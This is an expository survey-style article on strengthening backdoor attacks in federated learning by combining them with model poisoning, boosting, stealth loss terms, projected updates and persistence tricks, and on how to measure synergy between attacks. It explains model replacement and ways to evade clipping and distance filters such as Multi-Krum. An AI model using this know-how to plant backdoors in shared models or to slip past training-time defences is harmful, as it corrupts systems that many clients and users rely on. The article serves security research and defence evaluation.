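# Combining backdoor attacks with other poisoning techniques in federated learning

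## Federated learning, backdoors and other kinds of poisoning

Federated learning is a way to train one machine-learning model on data from many parties without them sharing that data. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to the model, called an update, to a central server, which combines the clients' updates. Researchers at Google introduced the term in 2016. Google uses the method for its Gboard phone keyboard, and researchers have proposed it for hospitals and firms that cannot pool their records.

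In federated learning, the server never sees the clients' training data, so it cannot check them. A malicious client can exploit this to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a particular mark. Backdoors are one form of poisoning, which means corrupting a model through its training, and attackers in published experiments often combine them with other forms. They alter the model update as well as the data, tune the mark, add more malicious clients, or run a second attack before or alongside the first. Many papers report a stronger backdoor as a result, but this may be because the attacker used more resources, not because the techniques reinforce each other. Which explanation is right depends on how the server combines updates and on what each term covers.

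### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round of training into five steps. The server samples some of the eligible clients (a phone may qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi). The chosen clients download the current model. Each one trains it on local data, usually by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of making small adjustments to a model's weights to reduce its errors. The server then collects and combines the updates, and applies the result to the shared model. The next round starts with a new sample of clients.

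According to the same paper's estimates, federated learning on phones draws on a population of one million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round and 500 to 10,000 rounds needed to train a model. Among organisations, there may be between two and 100 clients, most of which join every round. A compromised phone may therefore get one chance to contribute, or none, while a compromised organisation, such as a hospital, will usually contribute in every round.

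The basic combining rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg. In the notation of Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, lightly adapted, it reads:

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\Delta_{i,t}, \qquad w_i = \frac{|D_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}|D_j|}$$

Here $G_t$ is the shared model after round $t$, $K$ is the number of clients in the round, $\Delta_{i,t}$ is the update from client $i$, and $|D_i|$ is the size of that client's dataset. A client with twice as much data counts twice as much, which gives an attacker a small opening, since a client can lie about the size of its dataset. The rule is old and simple, and it is still the norm. Chen and colleagues list 14 platforms and simulators that all offer FedAvg, but only three advertise a combining rule designed to withstand poisoning.

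### What a backdoor does, and how researchers measure it

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model that sorts photographs into ten classes, including cars and birds. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual artefact to training images of green cars and labels those images "bird", so the model learns to associate the artefact with birds. Anyone who later adds the artefact to a photograph of a green car can make the model classify it as a bird. The artefact is the trigger and "bird" is the target class. The model still labels photographs without the artefact correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor.

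A backdoor's trigger can be a feature the input already has. In a "semantic" backdoor, for example, the model learns to classify all green cars as birds, so the car's color is the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with the "artificial" kind, where someone must alter the input when the model is used.

Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy (many papers say "main task accuracy") is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review with its own experiments, count only inputs that do not already belong to that class:

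$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(x \oplus g) = y^* \mid y \neq y^*\right]$$

where $f$ is the model, $x \oplus g$ is the input $x$ with trigger $g$ applied, $y$ is its true class and $y^*$ the target. The restriction sounds pedantic but it changes results. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 images, 100 of them birds, and a perfectly clean model recognises 90 of the birds with the trigger pasted on. If the birds counted, this model would show an ASR of at least 9% with no backdoor in it at all. The formula in Nguyen and colleagues' survey does not state the exclusion, so a gap of a few points between two papers may mean very little.

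When ASR is measured also matters. A high ASR while malicious clients are still contributing shows only that the model is constantly exposed to the attack. Persistence is the ASR that remains once only benign clients are training, and Lian and colleagues insist on reporting it separately, along with the number of benign rounds that have passed. Chen and colleagues add that ASR can vary widely from one round to the next, so they average it over the last tenth of training instead of reporting the final round.

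### Goals and channels

Most poisoning attacks fall into categories based on the attacker's goal and what the attacker manipulates. Untargeted attacks aim to lower the model's accuracy in general, while targeted attacks aim to cause wrong answers on chosen inputs without affecting the model's other behavior. Backdoors are targeted attacks. The attacker can manipulate the data on which a malicious client trains (data poisoning), or the update the client sends and how it computes that update (model poisoning).

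| Goal | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Flipping labels at random | Sending arbitrary or reversed updates |
| Targeted, including backdoors | Flipping one class to another; inserting a trigger and relabelling | Boosting an update that carries a backdoor |

Label flipping changes the labels but not the images, and its row in the table depends on which labels the attacker changes. Trigger insertion changes both the image and its label, though some variants leave the label correct. In boosting, the attacker multiplies an update before sending it. The table shows boosting used for a backdoor, but it works just as well for an untargeted attack.

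Sybil clients are multiple identities controlled by one attacker. They do not fit in any one cell because they amplify whatever attack is already under way, changing the attacker's resources but not the goal or channel. Avent and colleagues cite work that found federated learning vulnerable to both targeted and untargeted Sybil attacks.

Data poisoning and model poisoning overlap. Poisoned data produce a poisoned update, so Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning. They said it was unknown how much of model poisoning an attacker could imitate through data alone. They conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger but knew of no formal result. Data poisoning may let an attacker reach many more clients, however, because it only requires influence over what a device collects, not control over the training software. Targeted and untargeted attacks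 also overlap somewhat, since a targeted attack on a feature that occurs in every test image is in effect untargeted.

"Backdoor" refers to an attack's goal and "model poisoning" to its channel, so a single attack can be both. The literature classifies them inconsistently. *FAROS* (2026), a defence paper, divides model poisoning into untargeted and targeted attacks and treats backdoors as the leading example of targeted ones. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) gives backdoors a heading separate from model poisoning and defines them by trigger patterns in the data, then mentions that attackers poison data and model jointly. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists model poisoning and backdoor attacks as separate threats. *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning*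 (Wan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) first treats poisoning, Byzantine attacks (roughly, untargeted attacks by arbitrary updates) and backdoors as distinct categories, but a paragraph later splits backdoors into data-based and model-based ones, which is effectively the grid above.

Researchers also disagree about how broadly to define "backdoor". Avent and colleagues use it to mean any targeted attack. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, reserve it for attacks that need a trigger at test time, and put poisoning that works on unmodified inputs in another class. Label flipping is classified least consistently. Chen and colleagues include it among their untargeted attacks; Nguyen and colleagues count relabelling every "1" as "0" as a semantic backdoor; and *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) presents label flipping and backdoors as the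 two main types of data poisoning. A claim that somebody "combined a backdoor with model poisoning" may therefore describe two attacks, but it usually describes one attack with one goal that uses both channels.

### Why averaging weakens a lone backdoor

Averaging dilutes a single malicious client's update. Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, and the backdoor starts to work once a certain combination of weights has shifted by 1. The malicious client trains its own copy until it has shifted by the full amount. The other nine clients have no triggered images, so their updates contribute nothing in that direction. FedAvg yields (1 + 9 × 0) / 10 = 0.1, so the shared model moves a tenth of the required distance.

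Sampling makes this worse. If the server draws ten clients out of 100 each round, the malicious client takes part about once in ten rounds. In the other rounds, only benign clients train the model. Their data doesn't reinforce the false association, so the shift shrinks as they adjust the same weights. If it shrinks by 5% per round, about 40% of it disappears over ten rounds, and a client that adds 0.1 every tenth round never moves the shared model much past 0.25. Even if the attacker achieved the full shift and then left, less than 0.01 would remain after 100 benign rounds.

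Real networks are not linear like this, and the 5% figure is invented, but both effects occur in practice. Nguyen and colleagues report that in early experiments averaging cancelled most of a backdoored update and the backdoor then faded quickly. They say this is why few attacks rely on poisoned data alone. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* cites a similar measurement, in which dilution could make poisoning by false labels substantially ineffective.

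Poisoned data are sometimes enough without model poisoning. Nguyen and colleagues describe an "edge-case" attack that used images which benign clients were unlikely to hold, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, and gave them a false label. This attack worked with only one malicious client, presumably because the benign updates had so little effect on how the model classified such images. How quickly a backdoor fades also depends on the task. For FCBA, an attack that spreads variants of a trigger over 14 malicious clients, Lian and colleagues report that the ASR after 120 benign rounds was 99.5% on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), 79.5% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and 57.8% on the traffic signs of GTSRB. The toy example assumes much faster fading than this.

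Still, dilution and fading explain why attackers combine backdoors with other techniques, and they can try to change every quantity in the example. Boosting the update tenfold cancels the division by ten. Four malicious clients in the same round contribute 0.4 instead of the 0.1 from a single client. A trigger that the model learns more easily needs a smaller shift, and a backdoor placed in weights that benign clients rarely update should fade more slowly.

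Chen and colleagues calculate that if the server picks ten of 100 clients at random each round, an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a round. The chance that a given client is picked in five particular consecutive rounds is 1 in 100,000. Many experiments avoid this problem by placing the malicious clients in the chosen rounds by hand.

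### Defences, and what the server can see

An attacker's additions must also get past whatever defences the server runs, and these fall into a few families.

- Distance filters compare the updates of a round with one another and drop or down-weight the outliers; Krum, an early example, keeps the update that lies closest to its neighbours.
- Clipping with noise shrinks every update above a set length and adds random noise to the total, which limits how far any one client can move the model.
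- Trusted reference data let the server train on a small clean dataset of its own and, as in the method FLTrust, give more weight to updates that agree with the result.
- Model inspection examines the models themselves for signs of a backdoor, for instance by searching for a small pattern that sends every image to one class.
- Repair after training removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, or retrains the finished model on clean data.

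The first two families are forms of robust aggregation, and much of the early work on them focused on untargeted attacks. Backdoors are harder to catch with these methods. By 2019, Avent and colleagues could cite an experiment in which an attacker with 10% of the participating devices planted a backdoor despite anomaly detectors at the server, using updates that looked and largely behaved like normal ones. Honest clients' data also differ from one another, so an unusual but honest update can look like an attack. Inspection and repair often need clean data that resemble the clients' data, which the server in federated learning may not have.

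Most of the filters work only if the server can see each update separately. Secure aggregation prevents this to protect privacy. Clients mask their updates so that the masks cancel in the sum. For example, suppose one client's update is 3, another's is 5, and the two agree on a secret random number, 40. The first sends 3 + 40 = 43, the second sends 5 − 40 = −35, and the server can work out only the total, 8. Goldblum and colleagues note that the server then cannot screen incoming updates for corruption.

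Under secure aggregation, the server can still examine the combined model. It can also still enforce clipping if each client attaches a cryptographic proof that its update is within the permitted length, although in 2019 Avent and colleagues considered efficient proofs of this kind an open research problem. Designers of boosted attacks have often assumed secure aggregation because it hides the size of the boosted update. Chen and colleagues found that more than half of the industrial platforms they examined do not use it, and on those platforms the server can see when an update is ten times the usual length.

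## What counts as a combination and how synergy is measured

Papers on poisoning use "combined" for several kinds of addition to a backdoor attack, and a comparison that is fair for one kind may be unfair for another.

| What the attacker combines | Example | What a fair comparison keeps equal |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | Poisoning a client's data and also boosting its update | Malicious clients, rounds and poisoned images |
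| Goals | Planting a backdoor while lowering the model's general accuracy | Total number of malicious clients |
| Clients | Running one backdoor from four clients instead of one | The technique, since the budget is what changes |
| Stages in time | Inferring what data other clients hold, then planting a backdoor | Malicious updates over both stages |
| Attackers | Two strangers planting different backdoors in one model | Each attacker's own resources |

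One attack can fall under several rows. A workable test for a combination is whether an experimenter can switch off either technique and leave the other running. Adding extra clients to a backdoor attack fails this test, because with the backdoor switched off, those clients are just honest participants. They only increase the scale of a single technique.

### Hard cases

A typical backdoor changes both an image and its label, and it makes sense to count the two changes as one technique. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) defines a poisoned example as a pair $(x_b, y_b)$, where $x_b$ is the image with the trigger applied and $y_b$ is the attacker's label, so the new label is part of the backdoor. Neither change produces a backdoor on its own. If pictures of cars carry the trigger but keep the label "car", the model learns to ignore the trigger. Labelling pictures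 of cars without the trigger as "bird" is plain label flipping, which may lead the model to call any car a bird. (Triggered cars are then classified as birds too, so the ASR rises although there is no backdoor, and only the drop in clean accuracy reveals this.) If the attacker also flips labels on other images that carry no trigger, that is a second technique.

A client that poisons its data and boosts its update combines two techniques in one attack. Removing the boosting leaves ordinary data poisoning, while removing the poisoned data leaves a boosted honest update, which contains no backdoor. Pharmacologists use "potentiation" for a pair in which only one part works alone and "coalism" for a pair in which neither does. Both terms appear in *Analysis of drug combinations*, a review of methods by Foucquier and Guedj (2015). Of the 19 published attacks that Lian and colleagues coded, six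 use both data and updates, 12 use only data and one uses only updates.

Testing one technique without the other is harder when the attacker has tuned them to each other, as in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, which optimises changes to the input and the model jointly. If an experimenter removes one part, the other will probably do worse than if it had been tuned to work alone, so each single attack needs its own tuning.

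Two uncoordinated attackers who attack the same model are not carrying out a combined attack, because they share no objective, but their attacks can still interact. There are two success rates to report, one for each attacker, and both may fall. *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (2021) reports that the average success rate fell linearly as more uncoordinated attackers poisoned the same dataset, and that poisoning a larger share of the data did not offset the drop. Li and colleagues avoid the term "multi-adversary" for attacks with several triggers, because one attacker can use them all.

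### The two-by-two design

To find out whether techniques A and B reinforce each other, an experimenter needs four results: no attack, A alone, B alone, and both. Drug regulators often want the same four arms in a clinical trial of a combined treatment, according to Foucquier and Guedj. If $Y$ is the outcome, here the ASR, the interaction term is

$$I = Y(AB) - Y(A) - Y(B) + Y(0)$$

Additive interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), written for epidemiologists, calls a positive value super-additive and a negative one sub-additive.

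In an invented example, a model that has not been attacked misclassifies 1% of triggered images as the target class. The ASR is 40% with A, 30% with B and 85% with both. A alone adds 39 points and B alone adds 29, so if their effects simply added, the ASR with both would be 1 + 39 + 29 = 69%. The observed 85% is 16 points higher, so $I$ = +16.

Addition is only one possible benchmark. Another treats the two techniques as independent chances of success, so that an image escapes only if both fail on it:

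$$P(AB) = 1 - (1 - 0.40)(1 - 0.30) = 0.58$$

Against this benchmark, the combination is 27 points better than expected. The rule comes from the toxicologist Chester Bliss. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* describes his example of an organism exposed to two poisons that attack different vital systems. This example fits some pairs of attacks poorly. Boosting and data poisoning, for instance, act on the same weights through the same update, so they don't cause failure in separate ways.

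Even where the picture fits, the same images may be easy targets for both techniques. *Drug Combinations*, a review of mathematical models, gives Bliss's fuller formula, which includes a correlation $r$ between susceptibility to the two agents:

$$P(AB) = p_A + p_B\,(1 - p_A)(1 - r)$$

Here $p_A$ is the success rate of the stronger attack. In the invented example, the prediction is 58% when $r$ is 0, 49% when $r$ is 0.5, and 40% when $r$ is 1, because B then succeeds only on images where A also succeeds. Images that already look a little like the target class are probably easy for any technique, which would make $r$ positive. Experimenters can calculate $r$ from the test results, which list the images each attack succeeded on.

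The interaction term is also noisier than the four ASRs used to calculate it. If each ASR comes from separate runs and has a standard error of 5 points, the standard error of $I$ is $\sqrt{4 \times 5^2}$, or 10 points. A result of +16 points would then be weak evidence of synergy. Running all four arms with the same clients, data and random seeds can reduce the error.

### Ceilings and scales

The interaction term can be misleading when both techniques are very effective alone. Suppose the ASR is 1% with no attack, 95% with A, 90% with B and 99% with both. The combined attack beats both of its parts, but the interaction term is 99 − 95 − 90 + 1 = −85, which looks like severe interference. This happens because addition predicts an ASR of 184%, and no ASR can exceed 100%. With a no-attack ASR of 1%, $I$ must be negative whenever the two single rates add up to more than 101%, even if the combined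 attack never fails. The independence benchmark is more accurate here, predicting 99.5%, half a point above the result.

Ceilings are the most visible case of a wider measurement problem. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos et al., 2011) revives an argument that the psychologist Geoff Loftus made in 1978. Researchers usually care about a hidden quantity, such as how much a person remembers, but they measure something else, such as the share of words the person recalls, and the curve relating the two is unknown. Two effects that simply add up on the hidden scale can seem to interact on the measured one, and the reverse also happens. For backdoors, the hidden quantity is roughly how far the model's weights have moved towards the false association. As the weights move, the attack success rate (ASR) may barely change at first, then climb steeply, and then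 flatten out.

In the first invented example, switching to the odds scale changes the result from synergy to interference. An ASR of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Technique A multiplies the odds by 66 and B by about 42. If the factors multiply, the combined ASR should be about 97%, so the observed 85% is interference, although it counts as synergy under both addition and independence. Real data can also give opposite results on different scales. In a study of lung cancer discussed in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, the risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.95% for smokers, 0.67% for people exposed to asbestos, and 4.5% for people with both. The combined risk is about 3 percentage points more than expected under addition, but 22% less than expected under multiplication. The tutorial adds that if both factors have any effect, there must be an interaction on at least one of the two scales,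 so finding one is not very informative.

The interactions that remain under every rescaling that keeps the results in the same order are crossovers, where a technique helps in one setting and hurts in the other. Suppose the ASR is 1% with no attack, 60% with A, 30% with B and 45% with both. B raises the ASR when used alone and lowers it when A is present. A positive crossover would require a technique that lowers the ASR alone and raises it when combined with another, but a clean model's ASR is usually near zero and has almost no room to fall. An experiment on ASR can therefore give solid evidence that two techniques interfere, while evidence that they reinforce each other nearly always depends on the chosen scale, so a claim of synergy needs some account of the mechanism to justify its benchmark.

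### Matching the attack budget

Foucquier and Guedj describe a paradox that pharmacologists call the sham combination, in which someone divides a single drug between two tubes and treats them as two different drugs. In the review's simulated example, a dose of 4 from either tube has 25% of the full effect, so adding the effects predicts 50% for both together, and assuming independence predicts about 44%. A dose of 8 actually has 91% of the full effect, so both benchmarks indicate strong synergy even though there is only one drug.

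Backdoor studies can make the same mistake. Suppose that, in the toy model of averaging, a backdoor needs a shift of 1, and two malicious clients using different techniques can each produce a shift of 0.6. Each fails alone and together they succeed, so the interaction term is close to its maximum. But two clients using the first technique would also have succeeded. Comparing one client using A with two clients using A and B therefore doesn't show whether the attack succeeded because of the second technique or just the second client. The study needs another arm in which both clients use A.

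Budgets matter even more for preparatory attacks and boosting because of how the interaction term is defined. These techniques do not change the ASR on their own, so $Y(B)$ equals $Y(0)$ and the interaction term shrinks to $Y(AB) - Y(A)$. Any improvement over A alone then counts as synergy, even if the attacker could have gained as much by spending the same resources on more of A. Lian and colleagues define a resource budget that counts malicious clients, updates, poisoned samples, weight in the average and trigger pixels.

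Matching is simple when one client can carry out both techniques at once, because every arm can have the same number of malicious clients. It is harder when each client must choose one. If five of ten malicious clients plant a backdoor and five try to lower the model's accuracy, one fair comparison is with all ten planting the backdoor. Another keeps the original five and makes the others honest. The first shows whether dividing the group was worthwhile, and the second isolates the accuracy attack's effect on the backdoor. The results can differ because the accuracy attack might help the backdoor a little, but less than five more backdoor clients would.

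Pharmacology has a benchmark that avoids the sham combination altogether. Loewe additivity compares the doses needed to reach a fixed effect instead of the effects of fixed doses. If $a$ of one drug and $b$ of another reach the effect together, and $A$ or $B$ would be needed alone, the combination index is

$$CI = \frac{a}{A} + \frac{b}{B}$$

An index below 1 indicates synergy. A drug combined with itself has an index of exactly 1, which correctly indicates no synergy. In a hypothetical backdoor example, reaching an ASR of 80% takes 20 malicious updates with one technique or ten with the other, but only five of the first and three of the second when they are combined. The index is 5/20 + 3/10 = 0.55. This method needs many more runs because the experimenter must measure how ASR changes with the dose of each technique. Foucquier and Guedj cite the view that testing a drug at fewer than three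 doses is unlikely to demonstrate synergy. The method also can't be used with a technique that never reaches the chosen ASR alone, which rules out most preparatory attacks.

### Other outcomes when the success rate is saturated

If every arm has an ASR of 95% or more, a combination may still have improved something else, most obviously persistence. When Lian and colleagues replicated one well-known attack, all their variants reached 90 to 98% after the last malicious update and differed clearly only after 100 benign rounds. The four-arm design also works on the later figures. Suppose that in the ceiling example, the ASR after 100 benign rounds is 1% for the unattacked model, 30% for A, 20% for B and 75% for both. The interaction term has then gone from −85 to +26.

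The combined backdoor can last longer without fading more slowly. In the toy model, where benign training shrinks the shift by 5% per round, a shift of 2 stays above the threshold for about 14 rounds and a shift of 4 for about 27. Both have the same ASR at the start, but the larger shift lasts longer because it starts further above the threshold. Wagenmakers and colleagues describe a very similar case, an imaginary memory experiment in which people study words once or five times and take a test after a short or a long delay. Whether the better-learned words seem to fade faster depends on whether the researcher measures recall or the information stored. The distinction may not matter to an attacker, since the backdoor lasts either way, but it matters to someone trying to explain why it lasts or to choose a defence.

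Stealth can be measured by the share of malicious updates that a filter rejects, or by the ASR with the filter running. A technique that adds nothing on an undefended server might be the only reason a boosted update gets through a defended one. To detect this benefit, the experimenter needs to run all four arms with the defence on. The resources an attack needs can be measured by the number of clients, rounds or poisoned images required to reach a set ASR, which is what the combination index compares. A researcher who tests ASR, persistence, several filters and several resource measures has a good chance of finding apparent synergy in one of them by luck, so it is better to name the main outcome before running the experiment.

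### COAT: a study of attack compositions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* as the first systematic study of how different attacks can strengthen one another. They released their tools as COAT, short for "composition of attacks". In each composition, a support attack assists a primary attack at one of three levels. At the preparation level, it helps set up the primary attack. At the execution level, it supplies information while the primary attack runs. At the assessment level, which they also call evaluation, it corrects the primary attack's results afterwards.

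The study covers four attacks on models that have already finished training. Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer. The other three extract information. Membership inference finds out whether a particular record was in the training data, attribute inference recovers a trait that the model was not meant to reveal, and property inference estimates what share of the training data has some characteristic. Liu and colleagues found four effective compositions. These are the accuracies for a ResNet18 network trained on CIFAR-10:

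| Level | Support attack | Primary attack | Primary alone | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Property inference | Attribute inference | 50.0% | 89.4% |
| Execution | Adversarial examples | Membership inference | 66.4% | 85.1% |
| Execution | Adversarial examples | Property inference | 89.0% | 96.0% |
| Assessment | Property inference | Membership inference | 63.1% | 66.9% |

In the first composition, the attacker estimates how common an attribute is in the training data and uses the estimate to build a better-balanced dataset for training the attribute attack. Both execution-level compositions use the amount an image must be altered before the model's prediction changes. This amount tends to differ between images the model trained on and other images, and it also varies with the mix of the training data. In the last composition, the attacker adjusts each membership score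 according to whether the record shares a property that is common in the training data.

The largest gain is partly due to a low starting point. The attribute attack alone had an accuracy of 50%, equal to random guessing, which Liu and colleagues attribute to bias in the attacker's own dataset. On two other networks trained on CIFAR-10, the attribute attack alone reached 91.1% and 90.5%, and the support attack added less than two points. The third composition improved accuracy by seven points in a test on 100 models. Liu and colleagues equate that gain to training at least 300 fewer "shadow" models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target. Adding a third attack to the chain, by using adversarial examples to improve the property inference behind the first composition, raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 90.1%.

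These results cover only two of the four arms, the primary attack and the composition. For adversarial examples and membership inference, the missing arm could matter a lot. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that inferred membership from the distance alone, so the jump from 66.4% to 85.1% might come mostly from the distance being a better signal, with little reinforcement between the two attacks. Their experiments also show a clear case of interference. When they trained the CIFAR-10 model with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what a model reveals about any one record, property inference alone was 89% accurate under the strictest setting, but adding adversarial examples reduced this to 61%. They suggest that noise in the model's outputs caused the drop.

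COAT does not cover poisoning, including backdoors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge research in which poisoning strengthened membership inference, but they think it is too strong to assume that an attacker could interfere with both training and the finished model. That may be reasonable for a model trained inside one company, but in federated learning a malicious client has both kinds of access from the start.

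## Poisoned data combined with manipulated updates

The most common way to strengthen a backdoor in federated learning is for a malicious client to both train on poisoned data and manipulate its update. Training on the poisoned data puts the backdoor into the client's own copy of the model. The client then alters its update so that more of the backdoor reaches the shared model, or so that the update gets past a defence. These aims conflict because an update that carries more of the backdoor usually looks less like an honest client's. Much of the research since 2018 has alternated between attacks and defences that exploit this conflict.

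### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, proposed a way to overcome dilution, called model replacement. It follows directly from the averaging rule. Let $X$ be the backdoored model that the attacker wants to install, and let client $m$ be malicious. Under FedAvg,

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + w_m\,\Delta_{m,t} + \sum_{i \neq m} w_i\,\Delta_{i,t}$$

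To find the update that installs $X$, set $G_t = X$ and solve for $\Delta_{m,t}$:

$$\Delta_{m,t} = \frac{1}{w_m}\left(X - G_{t-1} - \sum_{i \neq m} w_i\,\Delta_{i,t}\right) \approx \frac{X - G_{t-1}}{w_m}$$

The attacker cannot see the other clients' updates, so the approximation leaves them out. The attacker trains $X$ on a mixture of clean and poisoned data, subtracts the current shared model and multiplies the difference by $1/w_m$. If $K$ clients hold equal amounts of data, the multiplier is $K$.

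Suppose there are 100 such clients and the backdoor needs a shift of 1 in some combination of weights. If the malicious client sends an update of length 1, the shared model moves 1% of the way. If the client first boosts the update by multiplying it by 100, the shared model moves the whole way in a single round. If the server clips every update to the normal length of 1 before averaging, the boosted update shrinks back to 1 and the shared model again moves 1% of the way, the same as with poisoned data alone.

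The example ignores the honest clients, whose updates matter more early in training. If each of the other 99 pushes the same weights back by 0.3, the boosted attack leaves the shared model at (100 − 99 × 0.3)/100, or about 0.70. Near convergence, with a push of 0.01, it ends at about 0.99. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the attack works in any round but does better near convergence, and that a smaller multiplier, which only partly replaces the model, can still produce a good backdoor.

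Whether boosting and poisoned data show synergy depends on how the attacker's budget is measured. One client that boosts its update by 100 has the same effect on the average as 100 clients sending the same update unboosted. If the budget counts clients, the gain looks like synergy, but if it counts the total length of the malicious updates, the attacker has only used more data poisoning. The second measure fits the algebra better, and it explains why limiting the length of updates is a natural defence.

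Model replacement suits an attacker who may take part in only one training round, since the backdoor works immediately after that round. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates it as highly effective but less realistic than steady poisoning over several rounds.

### Boosting with a stealth term

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of overcoming dilution. In explicit boosting, the malicious client trains first and then multiplies its update. In implicit boosting, it includes the expected dilution in its training objective, so the optimiser compensates for it. Explicit boosting was much more effective. The client trained on chosen inputs with wrong labels and used no trigger, so this was a targeted attack and not a backdoor in the strict sense, but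 the dilution problem is the same.

A boosted update is easy to spot if the server checks its size, or tests whether it harms accuracy. The refined version of the attack therefore adds terms to the client's loss, the quantity that training minimises. As *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) describes it, these terms keep accuracy acceptable and make the size of the update resemble that of other clients' updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' own version, constrain-and-scale, penalises distance from the previous shared model. *FAROS* writes the trade-off in a simple form:

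$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cosine}}$$

The first term rewards correct classification on the client's data, including the poisoned part, and the second penalises an unusual direction. A larger $\alpha$ makes the attack stealthier but weaker.

The same paper's experiments give an idea of what an attacker gives up for stealth. They simulate 200 clients, with 20 in each round, and compare model replacement with constrain-and-scale under plain FedAvg and under Multi-Krum, which averages only the updates closest to their neighbours.

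| Dataset | Server's rule | ASR, model replacement | ASR, constrain-and-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 65.2% | 13.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum | 2.9% | 26.8% |
| EMNIST digits | FedAvg | 95.7% | 53.2% |
| EMNIST digits | Multi-Krum | 35.9% | 14.2% |

On CIFAR-10, constraining the update weakens the attack by 51 points on an undefended server but strengthens it by 24 points against the filter. The constrained attack does better with the filter than without it, which the paper attributes to the filter choosing the wrong updates. (The paper's text gives 46.8% where its table gives 26.8%, but the pattern is the same with either figure.) On EMNIST, the constrained attack is weaker than the unconstrained one both with and without the filter, so adding a stealth term may weaken an attack substantially with no benefit.

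### Clipping and noise

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun et al., 2019) tested boosted attacks against simple limits on the length (norm) of client updates. The experiments used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with each person treated as a client and 30 clients training in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. Earlier studies had kept such examples away from honest clients, but this one let honest clients hold correctly labelled ones, which could repair the model.

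The first attack was ordinary model replacement. In the second, the attacker knew the server's limit on update length and stayed within it by repeatedly pulling the model back towards the shared one during training. With 30 clients and a limit of 3, the malicious update could have a length of at most 0.1 before boosting. The limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. It rarely affected honest updates, 90% of which were shorter than 2 in most rounds. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself, but adding a small amount of random noise weakened the backdoor further.

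The attack's success also depended heavily on how often the attacker took part. Sun and colleagues compared one malicious client in every round with one in every tenth round, equivalent to 3.3% and 0.33% of all clients, and found that the attack weakened once the share fell below 1%. Targeting 7s written by more people also made the attack harder, since the model had to misclassify a wider range of handwriting without losing accuracy on the main task.

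Both attacks combined poisoned data with boosting, so the experiment tested neither poisoned data nor manipulated updates alone. The clipped attack comes close to testing poisoned data alone, because its update, at length 3, is not much longer than a large honest update. Its failure suggests that plain data poisoning by one client in 30 would also have failed.

### Rare inputs and projected updates

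In 2020, Wang and colleagues published the edge-case attack, which uses mislabelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes. The honest clients in Sun and colleagues' study could correct the model because they had properly labelled 7s, but honest clients with no photographs of those planes cannot correct it. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar attack on language models that uses very rare words as triggers.

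The edge-case attack can use poisoned data alone or combine it with projected gradient descent (PGD). With PGD, the client trains as usual but moves its model back toward the shared one whenever the two differ too much. This keeps the update small enough to avoid clipping and pass distance filters. The two techniques plausibly reinforce each other, because the rare inputs in the poisoned data reduce the correction from honest clients, while projection gets the update accepted.

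*FAROS* tested the combined form against clipping with noise, the defence that Sun and colleagues had found promising. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the ASR from 63.7% to 15.8%, but it also reduced ordinary accuracy from 88.2% to 72.1%. On EMNIST digits, accuracy hardly changed, and the ASR fell only from 88.4% to 85.0%. Sun and colleagues' good result therefore did not hold for this attack, even on the same kind of data. But the comparison did not include an attack with rare inputs and an unmodified update, so we cannot tell how much of the attack's resistance came from projection.

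### Making the backdoor last

Neurotoxin, an attack published in 2022, tries to make a backdoor last longer by confining the malicious update to the weights that honest training changes least, which it finds using gradients from clean data. If honest clients change one weight by 1 in a typical round and another by 0.01, they will soon overwrite a backdoor in the first weight but barely change one in the second.

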